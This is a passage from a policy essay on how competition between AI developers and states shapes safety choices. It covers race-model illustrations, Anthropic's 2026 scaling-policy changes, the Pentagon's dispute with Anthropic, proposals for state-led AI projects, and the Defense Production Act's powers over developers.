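With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by making the cut. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there is no rival, the leader chooses total safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

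The follower never wins in this version of the model. The harm comes from what the follower would do if the leader were more careful. A leading developer can therefore become reckless even if it doesn't want to and nobody orders it to.

The risk is zero for a lone team because the model assumes that such a team has no deadline and can achieve total safety if it is willing to wait. A real developer with no competitors could still make a fatal mistake, so the model covers only the part of the danger that racing adds.

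Later research partly supports this picture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a simplified race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The paper concludes that competition drives unsafe choices, which players' attitudes to risk do not fully explain. However, these were people playing a game, and a ministry or a company with lawyers may behave differently.

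*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is less pessimistic. It models two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. In one outcome, the follower always races, but the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. This restraint is more likely if safety research advances quickly, if the hazard is greater and if the firms care more about the future. So a race between two developers does not have to end in the worst case, even if no government restrains them.

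### Adding a government to the model

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no government. The extension below adds one as a rule about which levels of safety the teams may choose. Its numbers are invented to illustrate how the parts interact.

Suppose a government forces developers to remove some safeguards, so that no team can have safety above 0.7. A developer without a rival would have chosen 1 but is now limited to 0.7, which makes the chance of disaster 30%. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the same order changes nothing because competition has already pushed the leader's safety down to 0.4.

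A government could instead forbid any team to let its safety fall below 0.7. Since the follower could not go below 0.7 to win, the leader could keep its safety at 0.9, because its lead of 0.2 exactly makes up the difference. The chance of disaster falls to 10%, whether enmity is 0.5 or 1. This is below the 30% that the rule permits, because the leader can use its whole lead for extra precautions.

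A safety floor has a different effect if it binds only the leader, as could happen if one country regulates its own developers while a foreign competitor remains free. The leader has to keep its safety at 0.7 or above, so the follower can win with safety just below 0.5, and will do so. The chance of disaster is then about 50%.

| Rule, with a lead of 0.2 | No rival | Rival, e = 0.5 | Rival, e = 1 |
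|---|---|---|---|
| No government rule | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Ceiling of 0.7 on everyone | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Floor of 0.7 on both teams | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Floor of 0.7 on the leader only | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The last row helps to explain why governments hesitate to regulate alone. A floor on the leader makes disaster less likely than no rule, but it also makes the other side win. If the leader's government shares its developer's values, the floor reduces the value of the result to that government from 0.4 to 0.25 at e = 0.5, and from 0.2 to 0 at e = 1. A government can therefore refuse to pass a rule that it knows would make the world safer, purely because of the rival.

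The model can also represent rivalry between states intensifying the race between companies. Suppose the trailing company would not much mind losing to a careful foreign competitor, so its enmity is 0.5, but its government thinks defeat would be as bad as a disaster and forces the company to act accordingly. The company's effective enmity is now 1. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. The whole increase results from state pressure driven by the rivalry between states, and it comes through the leader, a company that the government applying the pressure does not control.

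### What the illustration says about the test of cause

At first sight, the ceiling seems to pass the test of cause easily, because it produces a 30% chance of disaster in a world with only one developer. It also shows that studying compulsion only during a race can be misleading. Someone who compared the first two rows of the table under either level of enmity would find that the government's order had no effect, and might conclude that it was harmless. But ending the race would then reduce the danger from 60% to 30% instead of to zero.

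However, that conclusion assumes that the ceiling would remain without the rival. If officials imposed it because they feared a foreign rival, they would have had no reason to impose it without one. The ceiling and the 30% would both disappear, and the pressure would fail the test of cause.

This remains true even when the order does extra damage during the race. At e = 0.5, a ceiling of 0.7 constrains the leader only when its lead exceeds 0.35, because only then would it choose a higher safety level. With a lead of 0.4, the leader would choose safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. Its government's ceiling raises that chance to 30%. If that government acted out of fear of the rival, the additional 10 points are still due to the race, even though competition between the two developers would not have caused them.

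The first two positions disagree about whether governments would want the ceiling without a rival. The model cannot be used to decide between them, because its equations take the answer as given and are compatible with both.

### How fear of a rival can outweigh fear of AI

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. It argues from two assumptions that advocates of an American race to ASI need to make. One is that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, great enough to defeat even a nuclear power's deterrent. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

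They then argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect a race to be disastrous, because a country would have to get past three dangers to win it:

- **War.** If ASI would put China at America's mercy, China has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. It might hold back if it did not understand what ASI means, if the United States could hide the project, or if it expected to win. But an unaware China would not be racing, a project of this size would be hard to hide, and a China that expected to win would have to be dangerously close.
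- **Loss of control.** A system that could overwhelm the world's armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage also implies very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries. A country that raced in order to defend democracy could lose it at home.

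An example in the paper shows why a government might race despite all this. In it, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, and it considers every outcome of that as catastrophic as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk and, by the same reasoning, reject a developer's plea to wait. If it came to believe that the chance of a Chinese ASI was below 10%, it too would want to wait, even though its view of the technology had not changed.

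Katzke and Futerman think such a situation is a trust dilemma, in which a state that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these results only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine. The numbers are only an example, but they illustrate Katzke and Futerman's point that rivals who understand the dangers need much less than perfect trust to hold back.

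According to the second position in its clearest form, states race because they expect others to race, and a state that stopped expecting this would have no reason to pressure its developers.

The weakness is that Katzke and Futerman build this result into their assumptions. They criticise the case for racing on its own terms, so they assume, as it does, that states want only to survive. A government with other aims would behave differently, and their third danger, concentrated power, suggests one such aim. They count it as a harm to the country, but the officials who would hold the power might see it as a benefit. Such officials would still have a motive to build ASI if a rival held back, although they would lose an excuse for doing so.

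### The same rivalry as a reason to deregulate

Governments may also respond to a rival by regulating less. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) describes this response in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, where he uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief assume that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve.

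His American evidence includes President Trump's decision in 2025 to revoke his predecessor's AI order, on the grounds that its "onerous" requirements would threaten American leadership in technology. The same year, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the country might otherwise lose the race to China. The ban passed the House but did not become law.

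Abiri makes a similar but weaker case from Chinese policy. The government's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and another scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. But the rules kept security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons from public statements and successive drafts, because its internal deliberations are closed.

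In the race model, deregulation and compulsion both reduce safety, even though deregulation leaves companies alone. A government that deregulates sets no minimum standard of safety, while one that orders developers to remove safeguards limits how safe they can make their systems. If fear of a rival explains both policies, the view that state pressure is part of the race can explain why an administration would object to rules for AI companies and also threaten one of them, which otherwise looks inconsistent.

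Abiri also expects competition to bring closer state control of frontier models. He draws on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the American government responds to a shrinking lead with plans that include using the Defense Production Act to seize the data centres of companies that have fallen behind. The scenario illustrates how deregulation could turn into compulsion as a race tightens.

Abiri also argues that sacrificing safety for a lead doesn't work. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by skipping safety measures may soon vanish. He thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI makes a country more vulnerable to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control.

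If Abiri is right, the second position has a problem, because a government that acted only out of fear of China would want more oversight and would notice that deregulation was failing. He argues that the policy persists because it suits powerful interests: companies want freedom from oversight, and politicians want a simple story. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all invoked international competition when they advised the government on its AI plans in 2025. Some of the pressure that seems to come from a foreign rival may therefore come from domestic companies. Officials may also be mistaken, since people who sincerely fear a rival can still choose a bad way to compete.

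### A pledge that competition weakened

Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy shows that competition can weaken a developer's commitments without a government order. The policy sets out how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

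Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause dangerous AI development. The policy describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". It says that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

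The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' protections when it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can contain the risk.

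These conditions resemble the results of the race model quite closely. In the model, a leader gives up some of its lead to be safer, and has less lead to give up as the follower gets closer. The second condition resembles a minimum safety standard that binds everyone, which also lets the leader be more careful. Anthropic does not cite the model and could have arrived at the same conditions without knowing of it.

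Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the requirements at higher levels would be very hard for a single company to meet alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told *Business Insider* it acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. The government's failure to set minimum requirements therefore contributed to the decision alongside competition, even if the government ordered nothing.

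The policy also states that the danger it describes, one developer pausing while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had forced the company to stop while competitors carried on. In the model, too, the leader lowers its safety because of what the follower would do, without waiting for the follower to act.

The change came in the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention that dispute. The company kept its two contractual limits under direct threat from the government, but gave up its unconditional commitment to pause on its own initiative. The comparison is imperfect, because dropping a contract term and stopping development would affect the company very differently, but it counts against the idea that state pressure is always stronger than competitive pressure.

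### When the rival may not be racing

The second position depends on what the rival is doing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race was created and promoted almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of them probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

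This is compatible with Abiri's evidence that Chinese leaders see AI as an area of great-power competition. A country can want better chips, factories and military software without trying to build superintelligence. The distinction matters for American policy because the government might override its developers' safeguards to reach superintelligence before China when China is not trying to build it.

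If officials sincerely believe the rival is a threat, their pressure is still part of the race, because that belief motivates it. If the belief is mistaken, an agreement to slow down might help mainly by correcting it. If officials are using the rival as an excuse, the pressure has some other cause, and they would probably find another excuse. The American atomic bomb project, for example, continued after Germany was no longer a competitor.

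Officials' demands give some indication of whether the race explains state pressure. A government afraid of falling behind would be likely to order developers to release a model sooner, skip a test or give the armed forces a more capable system. That fear is a much weaker explanation for a demand to drop limits on the surveillance of Americans, or for a penalty intended to make an example of a critic, because neither does much to help a country build better AI than China.

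## The case that governments should have the final say

The officials who wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance argued, without reference to China, that an elected government rather than a supplier should decide how its armed forces use a tool. Supporters of state authority also argue that some dangers of AI are beyond any company's power to control, and that states have always taken charge of technologies that decide wars. Any of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong, and they justify different amounts of state power.

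### Elected governments and company vetoes

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Lawfare reports that he described a system in which Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply. He would not let a single supplier "dictate a new set of policies" beyond the laws Congress had passed.

This argument has force even for people who distrust the current administration. Voters can remove a president and courts can strike down an order, but the public can't vote out Anthropic's chief executive. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) compares Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the military a fighter jet and then decides which missions it may fly. He also asks readers to imagine a more ordinary administration in 2029 whose supplier,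 Elon Musk's xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. The Pentagon already runs xAI's model Grok on classified networks, so the example is plausible. Anyone who wants Anthropic's conditions to bind the government also has to accept conditions from companies whose values they dislike.

Reasonable people also disagree about Anthropic's two limits. Rozenshtein suggests that AI analysis of public information might help intelligence agencies find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes kill fewer soldiers and civilians.

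The comparison with a fighter jet fits Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance better than its limit on autonomous weapons. Its objection to surveillance was about the mission, whereas its objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that they were not yet ready. A manufacturer that warns that a jet's wings will fail above a certain speed is likewise describing its product, not choosing missions.

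The argument also does not show that a government may force a company to supply it. Rozenshtein thinks a company can refuse work it finds objectionable and lose the business, while the Pentagon finds another supplier. Democratic control of the armed forces therefore justifies ending a contract, but ordering a company to supply the government, or penalizing it for refusing, needs further justification, such as proof that no other supplier will do.

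The argument doesn't depend on a rival, so it would still apply after the race ended. State authority over developers would then pass the tests of cause and remedy, but passing them would not make it harmful.

### How much "lawful" covers

Rozenshtein points out that legislators wrote the existing surveillance laws long before AI could monitor millions of people at once. A shortage of staff used to limit surveillance in practice, and AI removes that limit although no legislator has voted to remove it. The Pentagon's demand to use AI for all lawful purposes may therefore defer less to elected legislators than it seems to.

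Very little law governs autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Policy gap threatening Pentagon AI innovation pipeline* (2026) reports that American policy relies mainly on Pentagon guidance calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment", rather than on limits set by Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has never had a clear definition.

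The Pentagon can also rewrite its own guidance, so a contract that refers to current Pentagon policy gives a developer little protection. On a Lawfare podcast in March, Rozenshtein, guessing at both sides' motives, suggested that OpenAI might sincerely believe that existing guidelines protected it in its Pentagon deal, while the department was content because it could change them.

### An ultimatum and an act of Congress

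Michael appealed to the laws Congress has passed, but Rozenshtein finds that Congress has set only some reporting requirements and governance structures, with no substantive rules about which military uses of AI are acceptable. When no law covers the use in dispute, an official who overrules a company replaces the company's preference with the executive branch's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, by 27 February lawmakers seemed to have contributed only a letter, in which four senior senators from both parties asked the two sides to keep talking when the talks were about to end.

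A defender of the Pentagon could reply that voters elect the president too, and that Congress gave the executive broad powers over procurement and defence production so that it would not have to settle every dispute itself. This reply has some legal support, since a federal appeals court upheld a narrower exclusion of Anthropic under one such statute. But in granting these general powers, Congress did not decide the particular question of whether AI should monitor Americans. Rozenshtein argues that Congress designed the supply-chain statutes for foreign adversaries who might sabotage defence technology. By February 2026 the government had used one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

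Settling such questions in contract talks has other drawbacks. Lawfare calls the practice "regulation by contract" and says procurement rules were never designed to answer such questions. After a public backlash, OpenAI used social media to announce changes to key terms of its Pentagon deal. The public influenced the rules in that case, but through a company's concern for its reputation rather than through the government.

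### Dangers that companies cannot handle alone

The safety argument starts with how hard it is for a developer to stop while its competitors continue. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a single government project could set one threshold for pausing, with no domestic competitor to undercut it. Company policies lack this advantage. Even before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its scaling policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

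Security against theft raises a similar problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Keeping out a determined state takes level four or five. A company at those levels might have to vet its employees' finances and relationships, restrict their travel and have them work in windowless rooms without their phones. It might also have to exclude foreign nationals, which American law generally forbids unless the government requires it. A company that did all this alone would work more slowly and lose staff to its competitors. Belfield therefore expects companies to do it only if the government requires and helps all of them to, and this requirement would work like the safety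 floor in the race model.

The benefits look smaller once other dangers are included. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare several possible futures. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers the present course of AI likely to end in human extinction. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as high if companies carry on with little regulation, and low if the US government runs a national project. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule rise from medium to high under a national project. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but Barnett and Scher take the dangers of AI very seriously and still advise against a national project.

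Barnett and Scher prefer an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let countries halt dangerous AI development together. Governments would also need the power to overrule developers under this plan, but they would use it to stop work. The safety argument is therefore much stronger for a power to forbid, such as the one the government used against Claude Fable 5 in June, than for a power to demand that a developer remove a safeguard.

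### Designs for a state-led project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safety features to make a government project less dangerous if one happens: ways to report danger, procedures for pausing, an oversight board, audits, a unit for geopolitics, research on verifying treaties, and limits on AI systems that do research.

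Under these rules, any member of the technical staff who suspected extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run. Increasingly senior people would have to approve extending the halt. At several checkpoints, such as before training begins or before staff use a new model internally, the team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Since nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced systems in time, Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project would probably have to pause.

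The board would consist of civilian experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. The existing Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is weaker because the Department of Energy can reject its recommendations, though it must respond to them. A binding board would restore, inside the government, some of the power to refuse that developers lose when the state takes over. But it would judge only whether a system was technically safe. It could block an unreliable model but not the use of a reliable one for mass surveillance, and the concentration of power is outside the paper's scope.

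Barnett and Scher describe their US national project mainly as a warning. In their account, the government merges the leading developers or backs one of them, uses AI to speed up AI research, and seeks a military advantage large enough to control AI development worldwide. They list seven ways this could fail:

- The American lead is too small.
- Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous capabilities.
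- The project provokes a war.
- Hardware or software limits stop progress.
- The project builds AI that it cannot control.
- The AI does not give a decisive advantage.
- Someone uses it to seize power at home, or politics prevents its use.

The project has to avoid all seven. If, purely for illustration, it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, it would succeed slightly less than half the time. If a government goes ahead anyway, Barnett and Scher want it to be able to recognise when the project has become too dangerous and turn it into an effort to halt AI development. It would have fewer domestic developers to stop because it would already have merged them. But its leaders might have to give up their own power, and would have strong reasons not to.

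Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies over a purely private or purely national project.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a hostile race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding armed conflict | Allied | Private | National |
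| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

Belfield ranks a national project above a private one on legitimacy, security and safety, and below it on every other criterion. The ranks don't show how large the differences are, and Belfield presents them as a contribution to a debate that remains open.

The allied partnership would begin with a pilot training run. If that went well, it would grow, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and eventually make agreements with adversaries. Belfield wants companies to join willingly, partly because nationalising the large ones would cost trillions of dollars or lead to long legal battles. Even so, the partnership might eventually have the exclusive right to buy the most advanced chips for a time. Private training would remain legal, but no company could train a frontier model without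 those chips, so the restriction would feel much like an order to join to a company that wanted to stay independent.

Belfield also asks for strict security, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts. Allies could object to American decisions or leave the partnership, but the United States would probably make the final decisions, so they could restrain it only as long as it needed them. They have some leverage because companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate much of the chip supply chain, but the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

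### Whether one project would end the race

Merging a country's developers ends the race between them, but it may intensify the race with other countries. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm foreign governments. China might join the race or threaten to sabotage the American project, whereas a lightly regulated industry would look more like business as usual. Belfield thinks that a rival with no hope of winning could accept American dominance, negotiate, or try coercion, from sanctions to military strikes. An allied project might frighten such a rival less, because the United States would struggle to secretly persuade its partners to join a surprise attack.

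Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose five developers in two countries merge into one project per country, and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5, the merger cuts the chance of disaster from 44% to 19%. If it also raises enmity to 1, the chance is 33%, so more than half of the benefit is lost. When teams know everyone's capability, the merger cuts the chance from 45% to 23% if enmity stays at 0.5, but only to 42% if enmity rises to 1, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. Merging helps in all four cases, but the model leaves out war and the seizure of power, which Barnett and Scher consider more likely under a national project.

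### Technologies that decide wars

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments bring every civilian technology that changes the balance of power under their authority, and that the same is now happening to AI. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the milder point that leaving AI to private companies with little oversight is unusual, because the American state was closely involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The best-known precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme after the Second World War.

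The argument is plausible as a prediction, but the fact that states took control in the past does not show that they were right to do so or that it made anyone safer. The historical record is also mixed. Belfield notes that the internet and satellite navigation began as American defence projects and later became civilian, and that the US government has had little interest in large nationalisations or state-run projects for decades.

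Part of Grogan's analysis weakens the case for compulsion. He argues that a government can keep control of military AI by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the government holds the weights, no supplier can withdraw the model or change the terms, so there is less need to compel one. Grogan also expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified branch that the public can't see or govern. If he is right, the historical argument conflicts with the democratic one, because voters can't hold officials to account for systems they know nothing about.

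### Leaving the decision to Congress

Rozenshtein accepts that elected institutions should govern military AI, and he thinks Congress should do it. He argues that Anthropic can't restrain the government for long, because the government can buy from someone else. A defence secretary's policy may last only until the next election, while a statute would bind every supplier and every president until Congress changed it. Congress could decide which systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon has to tell the public.

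Others have reached similar conclusions. Within a week of Rozenshtein's article, *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) called for Congress to get involved. LawAI proposes requiring the executive to get Congress's approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include limits in the annual defence bill.

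A Senate committee had already drafted rules for military AI in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, and that the military keep records of how the weapons chose their targets. It forbids the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in nuclear targeting. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The committee considered both issues that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon, and its draft is closer to the Pentagon's position than the company might have hoped. This supports the democratic argument, since it shows that legislators can weigh the same dangers as a company and reach a different conclusion.

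The draft was not law by early December. The House narrowly passed its own version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate's stalled (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Staff were still negotiating a compromise after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI provisions are largely modelled, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Democrats have promised more oversight of AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds that its form is still unclear.

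Passing a law may not be enough to restrain the executive. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes an administration that has denied Congress's authority to limit its power over defence, or refused to follow its instructions. Congress would then have to withhold money, investigate or impeach, all of which are slow and politically risky.

Congress could also choose badly. An order from Congress to supply an unreliable model for weapons would have the democratic authority that the Pentagon's ultimatum lacked, but the model would be just as likely to fail.

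## What governments can legally force an AI developer to do

Congress has not decided what AI developers must supply to the armed forces, so an official who wants to overrule a developer has to use laws passed for other purposes. Those laws give the government a strong claim to information and to products the company already sells, but the claim weakens as a demand comes closer to changing the model itself.

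### The powers in the Defense Production Act

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic and gave the company until that Friday to accept his terms. The Act's powers vary widely in strength. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks Hegseth probably had the most coercive ones in mind.

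Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information, and the Biden administration based its 2023 reporting rule on it. Officials can use such reports to learn what a company is doing, but the reporting doesn't change the company's model. Title VII also covers voluntary agreements between the government and industry. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, the president used that power in 2026 to bring arms makers together over bottlenecks in munitions production. Invoking the Act therefore does not always involve compulsion.

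The powers to compel supply are in Title I:

- With a priority order, the government goes to the front of a company's queue. It gets the same product as everyone else, only sooner.
- With a compelled contract, it makes a company accept and perform work that the company would rather refuse.
- With an allocation, it decides who gets a material, service or facility, and on what conditions.

Officials regularly use priority orders, including for software, but compelled contracts and allocations are largely untested. The government used its allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and it redirected vaccines and medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. The law professor James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea.

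The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that before using Title I, a president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute ties both findings to control over a material's general distribution, so an order to a single company might not need them. They would matter if the government rationed computing power, which is scarce in a way that a model is not, since a developer can run another copy of a model whenever it has the computers.

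### Three demands on a developer

If the Pentagon only wanted faster access to Claude, it could use a priority order to have its requests processed before those of commercial customers. The law behind such orders is well established, and Anthropic and the Pentagon never disagreed about this power. Every safeguard would stay in place, and the main drawback would be longer waits for other customers.

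A demand for the same model without its contractual limits is more contentious. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to add an "any lawful use" clause to all its AI contracts within 180 days, which conflicted with the limits in Anthropic's contract. Government lawyers could argue that the Pentagon would be buying an existing product on new terms, because the model's weights and capabilities would not change. Under the regulations for priority orders, a company may turn away a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that right. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

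Anthropic would probably reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. Claude Gov, its version for national-security customers, weakens this reply a little because its restrictions are looser, although Anthropic chose which ones to loosen. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side could be sure of winning. Rozenshtein adds that the allocation power is broad, which arguably favours the government.

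The government's legal case is weakest if it demands a retrained model, because that looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't normally produce. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and did not. The regulations also let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government's best argument from the text is that retraining counts as developing a critical technology item, which the Act includes in its definition of "services".

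Courts might reject that reading under the major questions doctrine, which makes judges sceptical when an agency claims vast power from an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech problem. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, the government would be making the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection goes. Apple resisted a demand comparable to forced retraining when the FBI wanted it to write software for unlocking iPhones, although the FBI relied on a law that did not expressly grant power to compel production.

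American law therefore protects limits built into a model better than limits written into a contract. This protection helps more to prevent accidents than to prevent surveillance or a seizure of power.

### Why a threat may be enough

Refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so Bullock expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. Refusing would also leave the company's customers and investors unsure who would win.

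A company may comply with a government demand even if it thinks the law is on its side. Suppose it sees a 70% chance of winning in court, and losing would cost it four times as much as complying. Its expected loss from fighting is then 1.2 times the cost of complying, before legal fees. Legal uncertainty can therefore help the government, which doesn't need a strong case if the penalty for losing is large enough. Baker writes that the availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage" for officials to get what they want by consultation.

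The threat against Anthropic was also obviously inconsistent, because Hegseth was calling the company a supply-chain risk while a DPA order would have implied that its technology was essential to the country. A judge would probably have asked him to reconcile the two positions.

Anthropic refused. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to them for classified work. Their agreement left Anthropic isolated, but it is weak evidence that threats work, because they may have been willing to agree without any threat.

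### The Act's short extension

Most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a short-term funding law (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) that moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The law also extended dozens of unrelated programmes, and it did not change what a president may demand from an AI company under the DPA.

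In late October, the law firm Holland & Knight outlined Congress's options in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Congress could pass a large year-end package, or fund the government into January or March 2027 and attach narrow extensions of expiring laws. Most of the DPA's powers end on 11 December unless Congress extends them in one of these ways.

A longer-term bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law until September 2031 but make Title I harder to use. The president could use the priority powers only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A contract dispute with a supplier would not qualify, but presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the condition might only force a president to make a public declaration before compelling a developer. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes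 to 0 in April, and as of mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one.

Developers would remain exposed if the Act lapsed. The government took its strongest measures against Anthropic in 2026 under other laws.

### Exclusion, export controls and secrecy

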